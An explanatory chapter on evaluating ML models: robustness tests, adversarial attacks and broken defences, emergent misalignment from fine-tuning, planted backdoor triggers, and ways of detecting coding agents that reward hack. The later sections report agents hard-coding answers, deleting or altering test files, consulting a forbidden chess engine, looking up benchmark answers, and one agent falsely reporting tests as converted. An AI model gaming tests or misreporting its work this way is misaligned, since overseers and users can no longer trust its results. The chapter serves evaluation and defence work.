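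For pass@k, the equivalent is to add problems rather than attempts. Yang calculated the chance of detecting one model's loss with a budget of about a million answers. With 4,000 problems and 128 answers per problem from each model, the chance was 88%. With 1,000 problems and 512 answers per problem, it was 49%, because more attempts at the same problems don't measure how the model does on other problems.

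## Testing beyond the clean test set

More test cases from the same source make a score more precise, but they don't show how a system handles inputs from elsewhere. The company's sentiment classifier may receive reviews full of typos, or posts by people trying to fool it. Clean-set accuracy predicts accuracy on some of these kinds of input quite well and on others not at all.

### New images from the same source

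The mildest change is to make a new test set in the same way as the old one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made one of 10,000 photos for ImageNet and one of 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes. They drew the images from the original sources, repeated the original labelling procedure and tested models from about a decade of research.

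Researchers had been comparing models on the same two test sets for almost ten years, and picking the best of many versions inflates the winner's score. If the later models owed their gains to this, they should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. In fact they gained more. With accuracies in per cent, the results closely followed two straight lines:

*ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2*

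*CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7*

The order of the models hardly changed either. The ImageNet model with the best original score came third on the new photos, but its score matched the top model's to a tenth of a point, so a company that had picked it for its clean-set accuracy would still have had one of the best models.

The models' accuracy scores were much less reliable than their ranking. Models lost 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet photos and 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images. Recht and colleagues think the main reason is how the images were selected. For ImageNet, paid workers looked at a grid of candidates and clicked on those that showed a given object, such as a toucan. When the researchers kept only the photos that workers had clicked on most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. When they matched the original set's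 click rates, it was 11.8 points lower. Both versions contained correctly labelled photos from the same website, so a model's accuracy on ImageNet depends heavily on which correctly labelled photos are chosen.

Recht and colleagues read the slopes above 1 as a sign that better models are also more robust. Harder images could produce such slopes by themselves, as a simple model in the same paper shows. Each classifier has a skill, each image has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference. If all images are equally difficult, then

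*accuracy = Φ(skill − difficulty)*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two classifiers whose skill exceeds the difficulty by 1 and 0.5 score 84% and 69%. If the difficulty rises by 0.35, they score 74% and 56%. The better one's lead has grown from 15 points to 18, although neither classifier has changed. The slopes are therefore good evidence that ten years of reuse had not ruined the test sets, but weak evidence that accurate models cope especially well with change. Recht and colleagues also can't exclude that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

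### Corrupted images

Photos in real use may be blurred, dark or badly compressed. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test set for this called ImageNet-C. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and pixelation, to ImageNet's validation photos at five strengths each. Some corruptions do more damage than others, so they compare each model with AlexNet, an early neural network for images:

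*corruption error = sum of the model's five error rates ÷ sum of AlexNet's five error rates*

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

| Network | Error on clean photos | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% |
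| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% |

Clean error predicts the broad trend in corrupted error, but two neighbouring pairs of models swap places. SqueezeNet does better than AlexNet on clean photos but worse on corrupted ones, especially those with JPEG compression. VGG-19 likewise does better than ResNet-18 on clean photos but worse on corrupted ones.

Corruption error can fall without networks becoming more robust. Suppose fog raises AlexNet's error rate from 44% to 80% and a newer network's from 24% to 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 75%, even though fog adds 36 points to both networks' error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error first and would be 100% in this example. They found almost no improvement on this measure from AlexNet to the ResNets, so the newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly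 because they were more accurate overall.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask anyone who does to disclose it. They cite earlier work in which networks trained on one type of blur did not learn to handle other types. BELUGA's left-out tests similarly revealed gains that did not carry over. A network trained on the test's own corruptions could get an excellent score and still fail on conditions the test doesn't include, such as a sandstorm.

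Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argue in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that ImageNet-C often understates how robust networks are, because it treats every photo as the network's first exposure to that corruption. In practice, a car's camera records thousands of sandy images in a row during a sandstorm, and a hospital scanner has the same quirks every day, so the network could adjust to them without labelled images.

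Many image networks rescale their internal signals using averages and spreads recorded during training. Fog shifts the signals, so the recorded values no longer fit. Schneider and colleagues recalculated them from the corrupted photos, which lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 62.2% and raised its accuracy on those photos from 39.2% to 50.7%. Using eight photos at a time was enough for most of the gain. The error fell by about 10 points in many of the 25 networks they tested.

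The adjustment can also change which method looks best. Without it, the training method ANT had a lower corruption error than AugMix (63.4% versus 65.3%). With it, AugMix had the lower error (51.0% versus 53.6%). An evaluator should therefore pick the version of the test that resembles the intended use. The original test is fair for a website where strangers upload one photo each, but the adjusted one is more realistic for a fixed camera. The choice matters less for networks trained on far more data. The adjustment did not help one first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and it made a larger one slightly worse.

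### Equal scores, different behaviour

Recht's line suggests that two models with the same clean accuracy should do equally well on other test sets. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. They evaluated the copies on the strongest ImageNet-C corruptions and on ObjectNet, a set of photos of familiar objects in varied settings.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
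|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet photos | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 points apart on pixelated photos and half a point apart on clean ones. Chance in the choice of test photos can't explain the gap on pixelated photos, because with 50,000 photos it would move each score by only about 0.2 points. Clean accuracy did not predict which copies would do well on the corrupted photos. A much larger network, first trained on 300 million images, scored far better on average, but its copies still varied by 1.9 points on photos with changed contrast.

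The spread shows that the training data did not determine whether a copy learned a bad shortcut. If high accuracy on the clean set had required the shortcut, every copy would have learned it, but only some did. Developers may therefore be able to get the behaviour they want without losing accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues saw this with 100 copies of BERT that had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but their tendency to link occupations with one gender, measured by its correlation with American employment statistics, ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy.

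In medicine, such chance differences between copies of a model could affect patients. Ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease performed similarly on images from the four types of camera in the training data. On a fifth type, their scores varied more than the smaller number of images could easily explain. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A hospital with the new camera could not have known from the standard test which of the two it had.

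So an evaluator has to test the copy that will be released. A good result for one copy is weak evidence about a retrained one, and a fair comparison of two training methods needs several copies from each. Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. On language tasks, D'Amour and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between scores on different stress tests, such as those for negation and spelling errors. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes another approach, in which Hinns and colleagues compare explanations of different copies' predictions.

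These results fit with those of Recht and colleagues, who compared models whose ImageNet scores ranged from 21% to 83%. Differences of that size are likely to persist when the test set changes slightly, but the copies of ResNet-50 differed by only fractions of a point. Clean accuracy is useful for ranking models whose scores are far apart, if the new inputs come from much the same sources and nobody has optimised the models for some further property. It doesn't reliably predict how many errors users will see, and it can't separate models with nearly equal scores.

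### Inputs chosen to cause errors

A person who wants to slip a banned image past a filter can look for the filter's weakest point, whereas natural conditions such as fog don't target it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to cause an error, usually so slightly that a human would not notice. For images, researchers often let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly no matter which permitted change the attacker makes.

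Evaluators can't try every permitted change, and testing random ones can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker needs only one. Evaluators therefore run an attack, which is a program that searches for a harmful change. If it finds none, either none exists or the search was too weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it.

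The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images and teach the classifier to label the altered versions correctly. A fast attack called FGSM alters each image in one step. It uses the gradient to find which way to move each colour value to increase the classifier's error, then moves every value by the full permitted amount. A stronger attack, PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. It finds more errors, but training with it takes much longer.

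In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) compared these attacks as training methods on CIFAR-10. They then tested every classifier with a demanding version of PGD, which takes 50 steps from each of ten random starting points.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against strong PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step from a random nearby point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
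| One step of double length from a random nearby point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven small steps (PGD) | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The first two classifiers are practically tied on the clean set, but the strong attack can fool one of them on every image. Wong and colleagues found that this vulnerability appears abruptly, with a reasonably robust classifier losing all resistance to PGD within a couple of passes through the training data, even on the training images. At the same time, the classifier fits the one-step attack ever more closely, so a developer who watched only that attack would think training was going well. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. It is also a case of specification overfitting, because one measure of robustness improves while another gets worse.

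Wong and colleagues suspect that the training examples lack variety. One step from the original image moves each colour value by exactly 8 or leaves it alone, so the classifier never trains on a change of 3, for example. When they attacked collapsed classifiers with PGD, the successful changes did tend to lie in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that a random starting point helps because it makes the total change smaller on average, and a one-step calculation is more accurate over short distances. The same paper found that when the attacker could change each value by 16, training with a random start reached only 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for training with PGD. Researchers have since proposed several other remedies, but according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), these don't adequately explain the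 mechanism.

Developers can't yet rely on a recipe to prevent the collapse, but detecting it takes little compute. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of 128 training images after each pass through the data, and treated a sudden drop in accuracy as a sign of collapse. Stopping training at that point saved the first classifier in the table, leaving it with 38.86% robust accuracy but only 71.14% clean accuracy. They measured the robust accuracy with the 50-step attack, which they did not use to decide when to stop.

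### Defences that only beat weak attacks

Published research had the same problem on a larger scale. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the system. Seven owed their apparent strength to what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. They made the gradient useless, so attacks that follow it failed, but the harmful changes still existed.

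A defence can obfuscate its gradients by passing the image through a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding its colour values. It can also add randomness, so that the gradient changes each time, or chain so many calculations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. Athalye and colleagues found a way around each. If a cleaning step returns almost the same image, for example, the attacker can run it normally but leave it out when calculating the gradient. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. These attacks reduced the accuracy of four defences to 0%, two others to 5% and 9%, and the seventh to 55%. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients, kept 47%.

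Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that an evaluator can check without understanding the defence:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker who can't see inside the model does better than one who can.
- Random guessing finds harmful changes that the gradient-based attack missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't help the attacker.
- Even unlimited changes don't fool the classifier every time.

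The last sign means the attack is broken, because an attacker with no limits could replace a photo of a cat with one of a dog. But the absence of these signs proves little. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had started to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases. In catastrophic overfitting, for example, the many-step attack works far better than the one-step attack, which is the opposite of the first sign.

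Carlini and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defence state exactly what the attacker may know and do, and then try as hard as they can to break the defence with attacks designed for it. Running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, because other people tuned those attacks for other defences. This is good advice, but it depends on the skill and honesty of researchers who would prefer their attacks to fail.

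Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a minimum test that needs no tuning. Their AutoAttack combines four different attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and the reduction was more than 10% for 13 models.

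One flaw Croce and Hein found is that rescaling a classifier's raw output scores can inflate its robustness score. Multiplying the outputs by 1,000 doesn't change which one is highest, so every decision stays the same. But the classifier's probabilities become so extreme that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. A standard attack, which relies on the gradient, then fails, and the classifier looks robust. Croce and Hein found a published model with nearly this problem, and dividing its outputs by a constant made the attack much more effective. AutoAttack includes a measure of error that such scaling doesn't affect.

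*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack to rank models publicly and includes more than 120 evaluations. It excludes classifiers that have no usable gradients, act at random or run an optimisation for each image, because no standard test measures these reliably. The software also flags results that may be too optimistic, and outsiders can submit stronger attacks. The leading CIFAR-10 model at the time had a clean accuracy of 92.23%. Its robust accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best attack anyone had found.

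People may optimise for a standard test, so Croce and colleagues keep asking for outside attacks. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack may not represent attacks that would work in practice, because at the usual setting it alters images so heavily that even simple detectors catch almost all of them. AutoAttack also becomes less effective as image resolution increases. Robustness to small pixel changes is also only one kind of robustness. Recht and colleagues included an adversarially trained model in their CIFAR-10 comparison, and it fell almost exactly on the same line as the other models, so adversarial training gave it no advantage on the new photos.

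### When the clean set shows the cost

In the fast training experiments, the collapse did not show up in clean accuracy. Sometimes a different measurement is needed to reveal the harm. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) studies sentiment classification of IMDB film reviews when an attacker may replace any word with a similar one. An ordinary classifier changed its prediction for one review when "found" was replaced with "discovered" in the phrase "I've finally found a movie worse than".

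A typical review has about 10³¹ permitted versions, too many to search, so Jia and colleagues calculate a range for each number inside the network that is wide enough to cover every version. They carry these ranges forward layer by layer to the output. If the worst output in the final range still gives the right label, no permitted substitution can fool the classifier on that review. This certificate gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper limit. Certified training includes the worst case from these ranges in the training objective.

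| Training | Accuracy against the attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With four randomly altered copies of each review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The certified classifier's true robust accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a stronger attack could lower its score by at most 0.8 percentage points. The 35.2% figure for randomly altered copies has no such lower bound, so a stronger attack might reduce it much further.

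However, accuracy on unaltered reviews, the task metric, fell from 89% to 81%. Since the specification metric rose by 67 points, this meets the definition of specification overfitting. It is hard to call it gaming, because the classifier has the property it was trained for. It is closer to a trade-off, and whether to accept it depends on the use. A company that filters posts from determined spammers might accept it, while one that summarises customer surveys has little reason to.

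Some of the lost clean accuracy may be recoverable. The certified classifier got only 86% of its own training reviews right, and Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation might help. However, in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove for a simple family of classifiers that requiring robustness generally lowers clean accuracy and widens the accuracy gap between a common class and a rare one. An evaluator who sees an eight-point drop should therefore check whether most of it fell on a small group.

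Jia and colleagues also considered a shortcut that would have guaranteed robustness by treating similar words as the same word, so that swapping them couldn't change the model's output. But long chains of similar words would have merged 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into one, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". This is close to a degenerate solution, and measuring accuracy on ordinary reviews would reveal it immediately.

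### Conduct outside the task

A language model may fail outside the task it was fine-tuned for. Developers often fine-tune a general model, training it further on a narrow set of examples, and then test it on similar examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which such a test would have missed the main effect. They fine-tuned several models on a dataset in which an assistant writes code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model built for programming.

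The comparison models make the result more convincing. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so further training on code is not enough to cause it. Insecure code that the dataset presented as educational did not have it either, so the security holes alone don't explain the change, and the context in which the assistant supplied them seems to matter. The models may have learned something about what kind of assistant would hand over bad code without a warning.

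A clean test set drawn from the same data would be misleading here, because it would count insecure code as correct. A benchmark of programming or mathematics problems would also help little, because it scores whether answers are correct and contains no questions that invite a toxic reply. The bad conduct is a side effect rather than gaming, because nothing in the training rewarded it.

To find such effects, an evaluator can ask questions unrelated to the fine-tuning task and compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning with those of a third model, fine-tuned on harmless examples of the same kind. The evaluator needs many answers to each question because a language model's answers vary. If 1% of answers are bad, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no bad ones, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance.

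### Planted triggers

The hardest failure to detect is one that somebody has planted. A person who can tamper with a model's training may be able to make it behave normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in the input. Clean accuracy can't reveal this, because the clean set doesn't contain the trigger. Breaking the results down by group or adding a second clean set from the same source won't help either. Corrupted images and unrelated questions will expose the failure only by luck, and the odds may be similar to those of catching the system that fails once in a billion cases.

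A planted trigger differs from specification gaming, though the two can look alike because a good score hides bad behaviour in both. In gaming, an optimiser finds a gap between the metric and the goal that the designers overlooked, and a better metric can close it. With a trigger, someone has chosen the bad behaviour and deliberately kept it from affecting the scores. Carlini and colleagues likewise treat tampering with the model as a separate threat from adversarial examples, and one that defences against altered inputs are not meant to stop. Ordinary performance tests can't rule out a trigger, so a company also needs to know where its training data and model weights came from and who was able to change them.

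## Checking whether coding agents solved the task or only passed the tests

A coding agent is a language model that writes, edits and runs programs on its own. Its task metric is usually a set of unit tests, each of which runs the code on one input and compares the output with the expected one. The agent can often read these tests or guess what they check, so it can write code that passes them without doing what the user wanted.

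Suppose an agent has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and it can see three tests. It might write any of these:

```python
# Visible tests: 7 is prime, 10 is not prime, 13 is prime

def hard_coded(n):
    return n in (7, 13)

def shortcut(n):
    return n % 2 == 1      # True for every odd number

def honest(n):
    return n > 1 and all(n % d != 0 for d in range(2, n))
```

All three functions pass the visible tests. But `hard_coded` contains only the answers to those tests, so it wrongly returns False for 11. `shortcut` treats every odd number as prime, so it is right about 11 and 14 but wrong about 9.

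Hidden tests, which are a held-out metric for code, would expose `hard_coded` as soon as they included another prime. They might not expose `shortcut`, which would pass every test if the test author again chose only odd primes and even numbers, such as 11, 14 and 17. Even a program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 60% chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests.

### What each detector catches

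Gabor and colleagues built the EvilGenie benchmark, first published in November 2025, to compare ways of catching such code. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. For each problem, the agent got a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, the test cases and a script that ran the tests. It could edit all of these files. The researchers held out 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, as hidden tests and didn't tell the agent about them.

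They counted hard-coded answers and tampering with the tests as reward hacking. They put heuristic solutions in a separate category, because a program that solves small inputs properly and returns a fixed guess for large ones might be an honest best effort. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning that the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. On the other 145, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

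| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and correct | 112 | 61 | 85 |
| Legitimate but incorrect | 31 | 51 | 54 |
| Hard-coded answers | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Altered test files | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Heuristic solution | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Deleted test files | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Open reward hacking was rare on these problems, with five cases in 435. It was far more common on the nine ambiguous problems, where Codex hard-coded answers to four, Claude Code to three and Gemini CLI to two. Some of those problems were practically impossible to pass without hard-coding answers.

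On the 145 clear problems, nine submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test, which is the pattern hidden tests are meant to catch. Two of the nine were hard-coded, three were heuristic, and four were honest attempts that each failed a single hidden test. The hidden tests therefore caught only five of the 36 submissions that involved hacking or heuristics.

Of the other 31, 27 had already failed a visible test and so hadn't earned a good score, which means they don't show a weakness in the hidden tests. They matter for measuring how often agents try to cheat, but not for checking whether a pass is real. The remaining four passed every test. Three were heuristics by Claude Code that succeeded because the test cases covered the possible inputs poorly. In the fourth, Gemini CLI had altered the testing script, but its solution was correct anyway. No hard-coded solution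 to a clear problem passed all the hidden tests, so hidden tests are still an easy way to filter out hard-coding.

A language model that read the problem and the final solution did better. On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no mistakes as judges, while GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate program that had an adjustable parameter. GPT-3.5 missed four hacks. These results come from only 12 confirmed hacks by Codex and Claude Code, too few to rank the better judges.

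The judges' record may also look better than it is, because Gabor and colleagues examined the submissions that a detector had flagged but only spot-checked the rest. A trick that every detector missed would probably have counted as honest work. They think such cases are unlikely, but an evaluator can test this by having people review a random sample of passes that no detector flagged.

A judge that sees only the solution can't tell whether the agent changed the tests. Comparing the test files before and after the run shows whether it did, but not why. Gemini CLI's deletions of test files looked suspicious, but its solution was correct every time, and the researchers think it had learned to clean up after itself. Running the final solution against a fresh copy of the tests keeps tampering from affecting the result, but the evaluator should still record any attempt.

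In everyday programming, agents often have good reason to edit tests, so an alarm that flagged every edit would raise many false positives. Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation, in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. One agent, which had to convert a set of tests to a new format, deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the tests had been converted. The agent's summary didn't reveal the deletion, but a user could have found it in the list of changed files. Across all the sessions, severe cases of misrepresented success occurred in about 2%.

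The people who maintain a software project can judge things that tests leave out, such as whether a change fixes the cause of a problem or only its symptom, and whether others will be able to understand the code. They may therefore refuse to merge a patch (a proposed change to the code) that passes every test. Maintainers' time is scarce, so most teams can't use their review as the main metric, but a team can ask them to review a sample of the passing patches to estimate how many they would merge.

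### Did the agents get better or only the problems easier?

Gabor and colleagues revised EvilGenie in May 2026 and tested ten models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, under the same conditions. They found no significant trend in reward hacking over time across all developers. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the newer and more capable ones reward hacked less.

This may mean that Anthropic's training improved, but the researchers can't rule out that cheating has only moved to harder tasks. Agents generally cheat less on problems they can solve, and a fixed set of problems gets easier for each new model. Comparisons between model generations should therefore include problems that the newest model usually fails.

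### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Evaluators can also make a test impossible to pass honestly, so that any pass is evidence of cheating. In the prime number example, the evaluator could add a visible test that passes only if the function classifies 9 as prime. A correct function will fail this test, so an agent whose function passes has followed the test instead of the instructions. This method needs no judge or hidden tests.

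Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini built ImpossibleBench from impossible versions of common coding benchmarks. According to NIST, the American standards agency, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. EvilGenie's ambiguous problems accidentally had a similar effect.

A contradictory task doesn't make clear what the agent should do. A programmer who found a test saying that 9 is prime might reasonably correct the test and report it, or assume that the client was using an unusual definition. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that ImpossibleBench can prompt agents to make repairs that they disclose, which isn't really cheating.

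Phan and colleagues used a chess test designed by someone else to show how much the framing matters. The agent played against a strong chess program and could secretly consult another one. In the original instructions, the stated aim was to measure whether the agent could beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do on its own. GPT-6 Astra consulted the other program in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the aim was to measure chess ability "with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the drop for GPT-6 Astra is far too large to be chance.

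A high cheating rate on impossible tasks doesn't mean the agent cheats that often in ordinary work. The rate is more useful for comparing two versions of an agent under identical instructions.

Evaluators can also plant a detectable shortcut in a task that the agent can solve honestly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) does this with machine learning tasks on tabular data. The shortcut works only on the public data, so an agent that relies on it scores well there and worse on the held-out data. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable hacks into command-line and coding tasks, so a program can identify when an agent uses them without a human or language model as judge. Planting shortcuts makes detection reliable, but only for the shortcuts the designers thought of.

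Another option is to remove the opportunity to cheat and see whether the score falls. NIST describes how the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance dropped by about 15%.

### When the tests fail honest work

Besides passing work that doesn't solve the task, tests can reject correct work, which makes an honest agent look worse than it is.

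SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks built from real software projects. The agent gets a project's code and a description of a problem, and must write a patch. The patch counts as working if it passes a set of hidden tests. These tests usually come from the change that originally fixed the problem, and developers wrote them to confirm that fix, without considering other ways to solve the problem.

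*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A date widget crashed when it received a very large year, month or day, and the agent had to stop the crash. The hidden test required the widget to return exactly "0-0-0" for such input, but the task never mentioned this requirement. A fix that returned the submitted values, as the widget already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test. Aggarwal and Hu call such tests overspecified.

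OpenAI tried to remove unfair tests when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three annotators checked each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 without major problems. It later audited the 138 tasks in this set that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Aggarwal and Hu recount that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected functionally correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model struggled with, and unfair tests are naturally more common among those.

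*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) reports that OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation after finding similar faults in it. In OpenAI's audit of the 731 public Pro tasks, an automated check flagged 27.4% as broken, and human annotators flagged 34.1%.

Such audits take a lot of expert time. Aggarwal and Hu tested whether language models could do them. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the task description and the tests, but not the original fix, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Each model scored the task from 1 (the tests check what the description specifies) to 4 (the tests depend on how the original author wrote the fix). They counted a task as overspecified only if both models scored it at least 3.

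They first checked this method on 206 tasks whose status was already known from human audits and agents' results. The two models together flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the fine ones. On the full benchmarks, the models flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%).

The 4% may understate how often the models wrongly flag hard tasks. Aggarwal and Hu took their examples of fair tasks from those that at least 90% of the best agents had solved, so they didn't measure the error rate on tasks that are difficult but fair. The 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Unfair tests could explain that gap, but the models could also have been flagging tasks for being hard.

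To separate these explanations, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the requirements that the descriptions didn't justify. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed on flagged tasks, and 61% passed. Counting the patches that passed as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 submissions. That would raise each score by 7 to 12 percentage points, which is often more than the gap between leading agents.

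Looser tests can also let bad patches through. As a control, the researchers made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. The model left those tests unchanged when it wasn't required to loosen them. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong patches, but the gap between 29% and 61% is good evidence that many were correct.

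Overspecified tests also make a pass harder to interpret. An agent that returns "0-0-0" may have guessed well, seen the original fix in its training data, or found the fix during the test. NIST reports that users of SWE-bench Verified discovered agents searching a project's version history for information about its future state. Overspecified tests can thus penalise an honest agent and reward one that looks up the answer, much as EvilGenie's ambiguous problems led to hard-coding.

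### Telling the agent more

SWE-bench Pro adds the missing details to the task description, as written requirements and descriptions of the functions that the tests will call. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* finds that such hints can give away part of the solution.

In one Pro task, the agent has to add a function that detects language settings. For the task to be fair, the agent must be told the function's name, its location and how to call it. A fuller hint, thirteen times as long, also gave the shell command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. An agent with that hint has less to work out, so its success is weaker evidence of its ability.

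The shorter hints may be enough. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 69.5% of 131 Pro tasks when the hints covered only the new names that connect the code with the tests, an average of 1.2 per task. It solved between 70.2% and 72.5% when the hints covered more names, up to an average of 17.2 per task. The largest difference is four tasks, which could be chance.

### Tests that accept wrong work

Some of the same benchmarks are also too lenient. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, which wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. These tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 changed rank. At that rate, an agent credited with 375 solved tasks would lose about 75 of them. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected patches partly cancel out in the total score, but they affect different tasks and different agents.

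In the extreme case, an agent can get full marks on a benchmark without solving a single task. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, audited agent benchmarks with an automated system, and their exploit agent did this on several of them. They sorted the underlying flaws into eight recurring patterns and turned these into a checklist for benchmark designers.

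This means a high score on those benchmarks can't by itself rule out that an agent got its score that way, though it doesn't show that the agents on public leaderboards did. Before trusting a benchmark, an evaluator should run an agent that does nothing and one that only attacks the scoring. If either scores well, the benchmark needs repair before anyone uses it to compare agents, and certainly before anyone trains on it.

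### Why direct measures of cheating disagree

By late 2026, two organisations were publishing cheating rates for the leading models, and their results look hard to reconcile. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released CheatBench in September. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December, which includes reward hacking as one of its 17 benchmarks.

| Model | CheatBench, overall | CheatBench, software engineering | Gray Swan |
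|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 4.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% | 0.7% to 9.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 10% or more |

A dash means no figure is given here for that exact version. Gray Swan's launch announcement gives only a range for a group of models that includes GPT-6 Astra. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, which also places Grok 4.7 in double figures. The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

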